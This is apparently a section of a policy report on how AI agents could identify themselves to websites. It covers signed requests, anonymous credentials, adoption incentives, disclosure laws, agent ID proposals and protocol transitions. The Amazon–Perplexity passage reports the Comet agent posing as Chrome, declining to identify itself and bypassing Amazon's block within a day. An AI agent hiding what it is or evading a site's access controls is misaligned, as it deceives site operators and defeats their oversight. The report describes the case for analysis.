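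One reply is that a Web Bot Auth signature identifies the operator, not the user. If a million people use the same agent service, a website can learn almost nothing about any one of them from its signature. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that large crawlers and platforms have little expectation of privacy, and that some will accept attribution in return for reliable access.

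This reply doesn't help people who run their own agents. Someone who signs requests with keys at a personal domain is the only user of those keys, so the signature identifies that person at every site. Users of large services face a similar risk if the operator adds an identifier for each account and uses the same one at every site.

### Who decides which agents are welcome

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that signed identities would make it easier for sites to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid (Noble, 2026, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*). Sites that admitted only preapproved bots could charge for approval, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford the fee. EFF does support the Web Bot Auth group's other aim, protecting sites from bots that overload them.

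Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the signatures "the right primitive" but criticises how Cloudflare decides whose signatures count. An operator has to register and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes an agent when its traffic drops off and restores it when the traffic returns. A new agent with few users starts at a disadvantage. Agent Community concedes that vetting keeps the list trustworthy for Cloudflare's customers, and it gives no examples of operators that Cloudflare turned away. It wants a neutral directory that is not owned by any company that checks signatures.

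The protocol doesn't require a central list, because any site can check signatures itself. In its charter for the Web Bot Auth group, the IETF also tells the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". But a small shop that relies on a delivery network will probably keep the network's default settings, so the network's list can still matter a great deal.

Defenders of authentication also point out that sites already block shared addresses and VPNs, and can block a competitor's known addresses without any signature. Cloudflare expects that without a better way to control automated traffic, more sites will require an account before showing anything, and articles that are free to read without a login will disappear. That is a reasonable prediction, although Cloudflare sells the tools that sites would use instead of logins. The prediction also doesn't address EFF's point that signatures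 would make selective blocking easier and more precise.

### Proving approval without giving a name

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof of belonging to an approved group that doesn't reveal which member is presenting it. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose using such credentials for agents. In the flight example, their design would work like this:

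1. The agent operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets operators. The anchor might check that the operator is a registered company or owns a domain name, or charge it $100.
2. The anchor issues an endorsement, a small signed file that the agent keeps.
3. The agent visits the airline's site for the first time. The site's moderator, which may be the airline or a company working for it, requires proof that an acceptable anchor has vetted the agent.
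4. The agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without disclosing the endorsement itself.
5. The moderator checks the proof and issues a credential with a usage limit, say 1,000 requests a day.
6. The agent presents the credential with its later requests until it reaches the limit. The moderator can check that the credential is valid, but can't tell which agent received it or link one visit to the next.

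Even if the airline and the anchor compare their records, they can't work out which operator was behind a request.

The proof also has to stop an agent from exchanging one endorsement for many credentials. It does this with a code called a nullifier. A simplified version is

N = H(k, d, t)

where k is a secret tied to the endorsement, d is the moderator's domain name, t is the current time window, and H is a function whose inputs nobody can recover from its output. If the agent tries to get a second credential from the airline on the same day, N comes out the same and the moderator refuses. At a hotel's site d is different, so N is different too, and the two sites can't match them. Rescorla and Barnes note that the draft protocol they plan to use doesn't yet seem to include the moderator's name in this calculation, which could prevent an agent from using an endorsement at more than one site.

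Zero-knowledge proofs of this general kind take far more computing and data than a credential does, so the agent makes the proof once and uses the credential for everything after that.

### What a site gives up

Rescorla and Barnes compare their design with a list of reasons for authenticating bots:

| What a site may want to do | Possible with anonymous credentials? |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests from each agent | Yes |
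| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as certification | Yes, if an anchor checks it |
| Admit only agents that take part in a scheme, such as paying for access | Yes |
| Recognise approved agents at shared or changing addresses | Yes |
| Tell agents apart from people | Perhaps, depending on whom the anchors endorse |
| Block or admit a particular agent | No |
| Audit what a particular agent did | No |

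The last two rows are deliberate. To exclude a competitor or a critical journalist, a site would also have to reject every other customer of the same anchor, which partly answers EFF's objection. But an archivist who can't meet any anchor's conditions is still shut out, and the anchors gain some of the power that the lists have now. Accepting many specialised anchors also weakens anonymity, because an agent whose anchor endorses only four operators must belong to one of those four.

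Usage limits work only if endorsements are hard to collect. A cheat's total access is the number of requests each credential allows multiplied by the number of endorsements the cheat has obtained. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a scraper that wants a million pages a day from one site needs 1,000 endorsements. These would cost $100,000 at $100 each, but almost nothing if the anchor required only an email address. Two operators that visit different sites can also lend each other their unused allowances.

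Anonymity also makes some attacks harder to notice. If a site sees 500 failed logins with stolen passwords, it can't tell from the credentials whether one agent or 500 made the attempts. Cloudflare describes the general problem as having to "pick two" when a system should be decentralised, anonymous and accountable. It hopes to get all three but says it doesn't yet fully know how.

An airline could accept an anonymous credential when an agent searches for fares, then require the passenger's name and a record of the agent's authority when it buys a ticket. An audit trail would start at the purchase. The agent would have to use separate sessions for searching and buying, because a cookie that lasted through both would link the passenger's name to the searches.

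### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a similar system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Shopify and the browser makers Mozilla (Firefox), Google (Chrome) and Microsoft (Edge). Shopify's interest is commercial, because an extra security step at checkout can lead a customer to abandon a purchase, as its engineer Ilya Grigorik explained in Tarre (2026), *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*.

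Mozilla's PACT is mainly for people using browsers, and almost any site could act as an anchor and endorse its users. For example, a VPN company could endorse its subscribers, because an attacker would pay as much for a subscription as anyone else. *PACT* describes two ways to include agents. An agent can carry its user's credentials, so that the user loses access if the agent misbehaves, or the company operating the agent can act as an anchor and endorse it.

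With the first method, a site can't tell from the credential whether a person or an agent sent the request. That protects people who use an agent because of a disability, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants agents to disclose what they are. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft of the protocol behind PACT, would also allow a separate pool of anchors for agents, so that sites could treat them differently.

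PACT hides which anchor endorsed a visitor, because a token from a dating site or a clinic would reveal something private. The moderator learns only that one of the anchors it trusts endorsed the visitor, so it has to give all newcomers the same initial allowance. In practice, this is the amount it would trust the weakest anchor's users with. It can later raise or lower the allowance based on the visitor's behavior, without seeing the current amount.

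When the anchor is hidden, the moderator can't see which anchor endorsed an abusive visitor, so careless anchors are hard to catch. Mozilla fears that sites would then trust only a few well-known anchors, which could become gatekeepers. Mozilla suggests a cryptographic method for calculating each anchor's overall rate of abuse without exposing individual visitors. In the July version of the MoLE draft, the section on this method contained only a note that it still had to be written.

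The system is at an early stage. Engineers discussed the design at a workshop in the spring, and Schlesinger (2026) wrote on 8 May that they planned to seek wider feedback at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. They published the main drafts on 6 July as individual proposals. *MoLE Protocols* (2026) still offers two types of endorsement and three types of credential. The IETF has set up a mailing list for the work, but not a working group. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not in operation on 31 July.

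### What each scheme reveals

A pseudonymous scheme falls between identifying users by name and keeping them anonymous. The agent or its user keeps one identifier at each site, so the site can recognise a returning account without knowing whose it is. Pseudonymous and anonymous schemes can be hard to tell apart. When engineers discussed an anonymous rate-limiting credential in July 2025, somebody asked whether it was really pseudonymous. *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025) records the answer that every tag the credential produces should be unique, along with a warning about letting users reuse a nonce. A repeated tag would let a site link two visits.

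| Scheme | What the site learns | What an investigator can learn | What a tracker with several sites' logs can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named (Web Bot Auth) | Which operator signed the request | The operator, whose records may identify the user | Where the operator's agents went, and so where the user went if there is only one |
| Pseudonymous, with a different identifier at each site | That the same account has returned, and how it behaved before | The account and, if the operator helps, its owner | Nothing from the identifiers |
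| Anonymous (Rescorla and Barnes, PACT) | That an accepted anchor has endorsed the visitor, who is within the limit | Nothing about the individual from the credential, even with the anchor's help | Nothing from the credentials |

The table covers only identifiers and credentials. A network address, a cookie or browser details can still link visits. An anonymous credential would therefore give little privacy to someone who runs an agent from a home server with a fixed address, and much more to a user of a large cloud service. Schlesinger and colleagues also describe a timing attack. If a visitor takes unusually long to present a credential, the moderator can guess that the visitor has only just obtained it and link the two events.

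### Rival designs or different tasks

Two designs could split early adoption if operators and sites waited to see which one won. So far, the engineers are largely treating them as complements. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare co-wrote both the Web Bot Auth draft and the MoLE draft. At the IETF's July meeting, the Web Bot Auth group's agenda allotted 40 minutes each to signed requests and Rescorla and Barnes's proposal. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, which standardises web technology. PACT fits her description, since Mozilla plans to take the cryptography to the IETF and the browser interface to the W3C.

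Cloudflare's division between signed and anonymous requests makes sense for the extreme cases. A search engine's crawler makes millions of requests and can sign them, because there is no user whose privacy needs protecting. Someone using a browser assistant makes only a few requests and has good reason to stay anonymous. ChatGPT Agent has features of both cases, because a large company runs it but each task is for one individual. Services like this produce much of the agent traffic that sites now see, and a site could reasonably want them to use either scheme.

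Disagreement about the group's aims has probably taken some time. In November 2025, Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the signed-identity drafts and wanted the group to define its use cases first, according to the IETF minutes. The charter had scheduled finished specifications for April 2026, but the group didn't adopt its main draft until September. The minutes don't show how much of the delay this dispute caused, and the objections may have improved the result.

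A bigger danger for the anonymous design is that the named one will be good enough. If signatures get popular agents into most sites, their operators will have little reason to register with anchors, just as domain owners had less need for DNSSEC once they had HTTPS. Small operators and privacy-conscious users would still want anonymous credentials, but they have the least influence over what sites accept.

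### Whether sites would let go of a revealing scheme

In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a plan for devices to prove to websites which browser and operating system they were running. It abandoned the plan the same year. Mozilla thinks that if sites had drawn up lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would have become virtually impossible. Google could drop the plan fairly easily because sites didn't yet depend on it.

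Names for agents would be harder to withdraw once sites relied on them. An operator can stop signing requests at any time, but a site that admits only signed requests will then refuse its agents. If names were withdrawn, sites would also lose the block lists and billing systems they had built around them. Moving from anonymous credentials to names would give sites more information and disrupt them little. Starting with less identification is therefore safer if engineers are unsure how much sites need.

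An anonymous system can also come to require more of its users. Cloudflare warns that a system that proves someone has passed a CAPTCHA today could later require an Apple or Google account, or a device from an approved manufacturer. Cloudflare judges such systems by whether anyone can still build their own device and browser and use them to access the web. It writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable proof, but by then sites that depend on those proofs might not want to stop.

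Withdrawing a scheme also does not erase the logs that sites have already collected. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for privacy than for security. They want the privacy protections to withstand a future quantum computer, because someone could record traffic today and use such a machine to identify the visitors years later. Credentials forged with the machine would affect only sessions after it was built.

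## Who could make agent identification spread

Named signatures and anonymous credentials both need agent operators and sites to adopt them, and either group can refuse. The history of IPv6 suggests that adoption will be slow, but agent identification differs from IPv6 in several ways, some of which make faster adoption possible.

### How far the comparison with IPv6 holds

Unlike IPv6, signatures are mostly an addition to existing systems, and sites that don't check them still respond to signed requests. The address lists and User-Agent names that signatures might eventually replace also have a much smaller installed base than IPv4. The comparison with IPv6 fits delegation and audit records better, because they require changes to booking and payment systems that companies already depend on.

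Agent identification needs action from far fewer parties than IPv6, which needed decisions from tens of thousands of networks. HUMAN Security found that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's agents sent almost nine tenths of the agent requests to the sites it protects in October 2026. Those two companies could sign most of that traffic by updating their own software. But the concentration may not last. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, predicted agents built into browsers and agents that people host themselves, which would add many more operators to persuade.

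AI also makes code easier to change. A coding assistant can write the software that signs a request or checks a signature, and update it when the draft standard changes. But easier coding wouldn't have solved the budget and vendor problems that slowed IPv6 in US agencies, and coding assistants also help people who write scrapers imitate ordinary browsers.

IPv6's biggest advantage over agent identification is that networks usually kept IPv4 to save money, whereas a fraudster leaves an agent unsigned so that sites won't recognise it. Better coordination won't change that, and caller identification has the same problem. A voluntary standard can at most get honest operators to sign, so that sites can be stricter with everyone else, and even honest operators need a reason to sign.

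### When signing pays

An agent operator gains from signing when

r·v > k

Here r is what the operator would gain if signing brought its agents better access at every site, v is the share of sites that reward signing, and k is the cost. Sites that matter more to the agents' users should count for more in v.

If r = 100 and k = 10, the operator signs once v passes 10%. One delivery network that covers 20% of sites is enough if all its customers turn on the feature that rewards signatures, because signing then brings in 20 and costs 10. If only a third of them turn it on, v is about 7% and the operator doesn't sign, so the network's default settings can determine whether the operator signs.

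Sites have a similar calculation. A site checks signatures when

g·u > c

where g is the value of recognising every agent, u is the share of agent requests that carry a signature, and c is the cost of checking. If g = 50 and c = 10, the site waits until 20% of requests have signatures. If a delivery network does the checking and c falls to 1, the site starts at 2%. A delivery network can therefore get both sides past the point where each waits for the other. No company could do that for IPv6.

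Browserbase and Google both expect r to be positive. Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, joined Cloudflare's programme because sites' defences against abuse also hold back useful agents. In its slides, Google calls agents "guilty by association" with abusive automation and argues that users, agents and sites all want agents to get through.

But some sites don't want agents at all. If sites use signatures mainly to block agents or charge them, r becomes negative. With r = −20, these checks make signing worse for the operator by 4 when a fifth of sites check signatures and by 20 when all of them do. This is a network effect in reverse, because each site that starts checking makes signing less attractive. Honest operators then stop signing too, and sites can no longer tell them from the rest.

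The value of r also depends on how sites treat the same agent when it doesn't sign. A site can make signing more attractive by treating unsigned agents worse, but only if it can recognise them. An agent that works inside the user's own browser already gets the same access as a person. Signing can't improve that access and might lead the site to turn the agent away.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

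The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click.

In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet had posed as Google Chrome. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused to change this, so Amazon put up a barrier in August, and a new version of Comet bypassed it within 24 hours. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

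Perplexity had good reason to expect Amazon to block Comet. Before the browser's release, Amazon had told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon also instructed bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out, through a file that bots can ignore. If Comet had identified itself honestly, it would probably have lost access to the largest online shop.

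Amazon has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites for its customers. Perplexity said in response to the suit that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. If the order had lasted, operators would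 have had a strong reason not to send agents to sites that had refused them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the reasoning. The law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges considered the Assistant a tool, so the user was the person accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's computer and never contacted Amazon's computers.

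Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the law applies to AI agents. The judges kept it narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

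A footnote in the ruling leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. In comments under McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. He sees no easy answer, because sites need legal backing against hostile traffic but also tend to claim more power to exclude than they should have.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The case has therefore returned to the district court, and the appeals court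 didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself to a site.

Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the day before it filed that complaint, after Meta declined its request to be removed from the service. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent couldn't see passwords. Muse browses from cloud servers, which makes it easier to recognise than Comet, and Amazon was able to block it even though its requests weren't signed. Meta began signing some requests about three weeks later, but there is no evidence that the block was the reason.

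The appeals court's reasoning may not protect an agent like Muse, because the operator's own server contacts the shop. If later courts draw that distinction, operators will be legally safer running agents on users' computers, where sites have the most trouble identifying them.

Amazon's spokesperson asked that agents operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Operators would find it much easier to agree to openness if they didn't also have to accept refusals. A law could both require agents to identify themselves and limit a site's grounds for refusing them, but shops would then lose some freedom to choose whom they deal with.

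### Delivery networks

Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network, the same share as in the example. At a briefing in August 2026, it estimated that bots made about 60% of requests for web pages, and that agent traffic had grown by about 1,700%, or eighteenfold, in a year. DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* ("How the web and runtime environments for AI agents differ from those for humans") reported these figures, which don't include the total amount of agent traffic.

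Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) argues that a cloud-hosted agent hides the user from the site and leaves the site to pay when something goes wrong. Rijo reports that it lists 14 problems, nearly all of which cost sites more than anyone else. They include disputed orders and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the adverts. Cloudflare proposes that users and sites keep the same business relationship and security duties whether or not an agent comes between them.

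Sites have often blocked intermediaries such as VPNs and asked users to switch them off. Cloudflare expects this to stop working once most traffic comes from agents, though it gives no date. If Cloudflare is right, an individual shop has the most bargaining power now, when it would lose few sales by refusing unidentified agents. A content delivery network that serves a fifth of the web would keep its bargaining power for longer, because agent operators can't easily do without that many sites.

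The paper also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals for agent and user identity to the IETF. Cloudflare did not name its members. It matters a great deal whether large operators such as Meta and OpenAI have joined. A coalition made up only of sites could agree on how to restrict agents, which would lower r, but it couldn't make anyone sign. Cloudflare's customers are mainly sites, so its account of who bears the costs should be read with some caution.

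Operators have their own reasons to cooperate. Google notes in its slides that abusive users damage the reputation of the whole agent service, so its operator benefits if sites report them. Google wanted a way for sites to tell an operator that a particular interaction had been harmful, and a signature would show the site which operator to contact.

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls that site owners can use now, including one that blocks certain agents only on pages with adverts. A newspaper can use it to keep an agent away from its articles while still letting the agent buy a subscription. But this kind of blocking makes r negative for an operator whose agent mostly reads articles.

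Sites can also charge agents for access, as Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) proposes. Signing can still be worthwhile for the operator. If access at every site is worth 100 and the charges total 60, r is 40, and the operator signs once 25% of sites reward signing, compared with 10% without charges. A fee removes the incentive to sign only if it exceeds the value of access or if unsigned agents can get in free.

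Payment may also reduce the need for identification. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August and made identity optional. A publisher that mostly wants money has little reason to ask who is paying. Wallets could therefore become a workaround like NAT, because they let publishers get paid without identifying anyone.

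### Card networks

Shops have more reason to welcome agents than publishers do, because agents can bring them sales. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which both use Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise approved agents. When Cloudflare (2025) announced the partnership, Visa's Jack Forestell said that merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers.

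Card networks have contracts with both sides of a payment and can decide who pays for fraud. In October 2015, the US networks moved the cost of certain counterfeit-card fraud to the shop or the card's issuer, whichever had not adopted chip cards. They could set a similar rule for agents. For example, the issuer could bear the loss on a disputed purchase if the agent had signed its request and shown the user's consent, and the shop could bear it otherwise. Shops would then favor agents that sign their requests, even without a government order.

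Such a rule would cover only purchases, just as the card networks' demand for HTTPS did little to spread it beyond shops and banks. It would also miss some purchases by agents, because an agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page may look exactly like the customer. Shops would have a stronger motive to detect these agents but no better way to do it.

### Model developers

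The companies that make AI models could require their customers to sign their agents' web requests, and cut off those who don't. But compliance would be hard to check, because these companies normally see the text and images that an agent sends to the model, not the web requests that the agent's software makes afterwards. A customer that disliked the rule could also switch to another company's model.

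Developers have more control when they also run the agent, as OpenAI, Google and Meta do. Companies that host agents for others are also well placed, because the requests leave from their own servers. In its slides, Google expects customers to build many different agents on the same platform and base model. It suggests that sites should be able to see both the platform and the individual agent, so that one customer's misconduct doesn't count against the others.

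The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has even less influence. It can publish a version that signs requests by default, but it can't stop a user from removing the signing code.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. They say little about what an agent must tell a website.

| Measure | Who has the duty | What it requires |
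|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot law (in force since 2019) | Anyone who uses a bot to promote a sale or influence a vote | Don't deceive people about the bot's artificial identity |
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | Disclose it when a consumer clearly asks |
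| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | Disclose it if a reasonable consumer might be misled |
| US BOTS Act (2016) | Anyone who buys event tickets online | Don't get round a ticket site's security controls or purchase limits |
| China's labelling measures (in force since September 2025) | Providers of services that generate content, and platforms that distribute it | Label AI-generated content and record the provider's name or code in the file |

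None of these measures requires an agent to tell a website who operates it. Article 50 comes closest in Europe. Its duty to inform people took effect on 2 August 2026, and a company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty probably covers an agent that phones a hotel to ask about a room, because a person answers. It is doubtful that filling in an airline's booking form counts as interacting directly with a person, since the agent is contacting a server.

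The US ticket law forbids people to get past a ticket site's controls but doesn't require software to identify itself, so it applies equally to anonymous and named software. The Comet ruling leaves other shops without comparable protection against an agent on a customer's computer, unless they can rely on contracts. State disclosure laws face some uncertainty because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

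China's labelling measures help investigators trace a picture or text to the service that generated it. They don't make an agent's request for a fare traceable, because the request isn't that kind of content. But Chinese law requires many online services to verify their users' real names, which can identify the person behind an account whether or not an agent is using it.

Demand for agent identity is growing within government. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for "a common identity system" covering people, devices and AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. The proposal concerns agents on the government's own systems, where an agency can refuse any agent without an ID. It might encourage vendors to build better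 products, as the federal IPv6 orders may have done, but it requires nothing of businesses such as airlines and shops.

### Proposals for agent IDs and registers

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, for example to a single chat session. Anyone who deals with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. They compare this to aircraft, where investigators need to know about a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model.

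An ID for each session is more precise than a Web Bot Auth signature, which normally identifies only the operator. If one session of an AI travel agent started buying the same ticket repeatedly, the airline could report that session and leave the others alone. Separate IDs also make it harder to track a user across sites, as long as the operator keeps the link between user and session private. However, the operator has to keep more records. Chan and his co-authors think IDs are most justified when an AI system can have a large impact, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

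Chan and a partly different group set out a broader plan in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). By agent infrastructure, they mean shared systems outside the agents themselves, much as HTTPS is outside any one website. These systems would do three jobs:

- **Attribution:** link an agent's actions to a person or company, and certify facts about how the agent behaves.
- **Interaction:** let agents communicate and make commitments to one another, perhaps over channels that keep their traffic separate from human traffic.
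- **Detection and remedy:** report incidents and undo harmful actions.

The last of these jobs gives operators and users a reason to accept identification. A user whose agent bought a €420 ticket by mistake would probably want a way to cancel the purchase, and an airline could offer one only to agents it could link to an accountable party. In the model, a benefit like this raises r, and the airline does not have to restrict anyone else.

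*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but can't establish who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper proposes an independent register that ties each AI system to at least one legal person, and calls for organisations to admit only registered agents.

Courts can sometimes assign responsibility without a register. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In that case everyone knew whose chatbot it was. A register would help more when a site doesn't know who sent the agent, but people who don't want to be found would be the least likely to register. Blycha and colleagues list participants who stay outside their design as one of its limits.

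### Agents on people's own computers

An open-weight agent on a home computer may have no operator apart from its user, and a site may be unable to tell it from a person. The duties that lawmakers or companies might impose therefore differ greatly in how well anyone could enforce them:

| Duty | Could anyone enforce it against a local open-weight agent? |
|---|---|
| The model's developer must build in signing | Only at release, because users can remove the code |
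| The agent's user must sign or disclose | Rarely, because a site has to detect the agent and find the user first |
| A cloud company must check who rents its servers | Not if the agent runs on the user's own computer |
| Shops and banks must verify authority for large purchases | Yes, because they can refuse the transaction |
| A service must verify the person who opens an account | Yes, but this shows who is responsible, not whether software is acting |
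| Nobody may get round purchase limits | Sometimes, mainly against people who do it on a large scale |

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues also consider agents that no large company runs. They suggest working through the suppliers of an agent's computing power, tools and services. Suppliers of computing power matter less when a model fits on a home computer, but banks, shops and other services still matter because an agent has to deal with one of them to spend money or open an account.

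A requirement tied to the transaction also works without determining whether a person or an agent is making the transaction. A bank can ask the customer to confirm a €5,000 transfer in either case. Such a requirement doesn't protect against agents that only read pages or post messages, so a site has to rely on rate limits or anonymous credentials for those.

The ticket law shows how enforcement against private software works in practice. Congress passed it in 2016, and the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under it in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. It accused them of using automated software and hundreds of false accounts to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The penalties came to more than $31 million, but the settlements required only about $3.7 million because the brokers couldn't pay the full amount.

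## Designing an identity protocol that can itself be replaced

If delivery networks or card networks get most agents to sign their requests, the signing protocol will have an installed base of its own. Engineers will still have to change it one day, if only because researchers keep finding ways to break old cryptography. The choices designers make now, while few agents use the protocol, will partly determine how hard it is to change.

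### What a transition plan should contain

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises the IETF on long-term design, has studied why some protocols spread and how to replace them. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) found that early success depended mainly on meeting a real need and on letting people adopt the protocol one at a time. Technical quality was seldom the main reason for early success, but it mattered more later, when very successful protocols had to handle uses and numbers of users their designers had not expected.

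In the IAB's 2017 review of transitions, Thaler recommends that a plan for replacing a protocol contain at least six things:

- an account of what people have already deployed, including versions that depart from the standard
- the incentives of each party that has to act
- the phases of the change, with criteria for moving from one to the next
- a way to measure progress
- a fallback in case the change fails
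- a way to tell the parties about the plan and hear their objections

On World IPv6 Day in June 2011, large websites turned on IPv6 and, as a simple fallback, planned to turn it off after 24 hours. Some found no problems and left it on.

Thaler is sceptical of timetables because nobody can impose one on thousands of independent organisations. The United States could end analogue television on a fixed date in June 2009 because every station needed a government licence to broadcast. Without that kind of control, a criterion such as "remove the old form when its use falls below a set level" may work better.

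The IAB also tried to stop workarounds from becoming permanent by recommending that any technique for getting applications through NAT come with an exit strategy. The IAB doesn't approve standards, so it had to leave enforcement to the steering group that does.

### Why TLS 1.3 imitates TLS 1.2

TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, was supposed to be easy to update. A browser sends the highest version number it supports, and a server that supports only an older version replies with that one. But TLS 1.2 had been the newest version since 2008, and some developers had never tested their software with a higher version number. When browsers offered TLS 1.3, some servers closed the connection instead of replying with 1.2.

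Engineers call a protocol ossified when its specification allows changes, but so much equipment depends on it staying the same that making those changes breaks things. Company firewalls and filters made this worse because they inspect connections between other people's computers. When Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, filtering equipment from Blue Coat cut off connections, and Google had to turn TLS 1.3 off again.

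In browser makers' tests, the new version generally broke a few per cent of connections at most. That is still more than a browser maker can accept, because a user who can't open a page will blame the browser and may try another one.

The engineers got round the faulty servers by leaving the old version field at 1.2, so that field no longer announces new versions. A browser now announces TLS 1.3 in a separate extension, which older servers ignore. Some network equipment between browser and server still rejected the server's unfamiliar reply, so the final standard, published in 2018, makes the start of a connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session, including a message that does nothing in TLS 1.3.

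### Sending dummy values on purpose

The GREASE standard (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to keep the remaining options usable. The IETF reserved 16 meaningless values, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A, and a browser mixes some of them at random into the lists of options it sends. Servers are supposed to ignore them. If a server rejects unknown values instead, it fails immediately with current browsers, so its developers are likely to notice the fault before they ship it.

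*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), a later IAB document, argues that frequent real changes work better than dummy values. Dummy values show that a server ignores what it doesn't understand, but not that it would handle a real new option correctly. A careless developer could also write code that ignores the 16 reserved values and rejects every other unknown one.

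### Six rules applied to Web Bot Auth

The history of IPv6, TLS and the other standards suggests six rules for a protocol that identifies agents. It should benefit its first adopters, work alongside unsigned traffic, keep an agent's identifier separate from its key, keep its mechanisms for change in use, set end dates for temporary forms, and let outsiders measure its use. Web Bot Auth, as Meunier and Major describe it in their September 2026 draft, follows the first three fairly well.

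One operator and one site can use the protocol without anyone else adopting it. The site can start by refusing an unsigned request and asking for a signature, and an agent that supports the protocol can then sign the request and resend it. A person's browser can't do this, so the method suits only requests that the site already believes are automated.

Requests without a usable signature still go through the site's existing defences. Meunier and Major also advise operators to let anyone fetch their key directories without a signature. Otherwise, a site might have to prove its own identity before it could check an agent's. If an operator's server goes down briefly, sites that have already stored its keys can still use them to identify the agent.

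The agent's identifier is the web address of its keys, so an operator can change keys without losing its reputation. If a site can't link a key to an address, it has to treat the operator's next key as a stranger's. But if an operator lets its domain name lapse, the next buyer can publish new keys at the same address and inherit the old operator's reputation.

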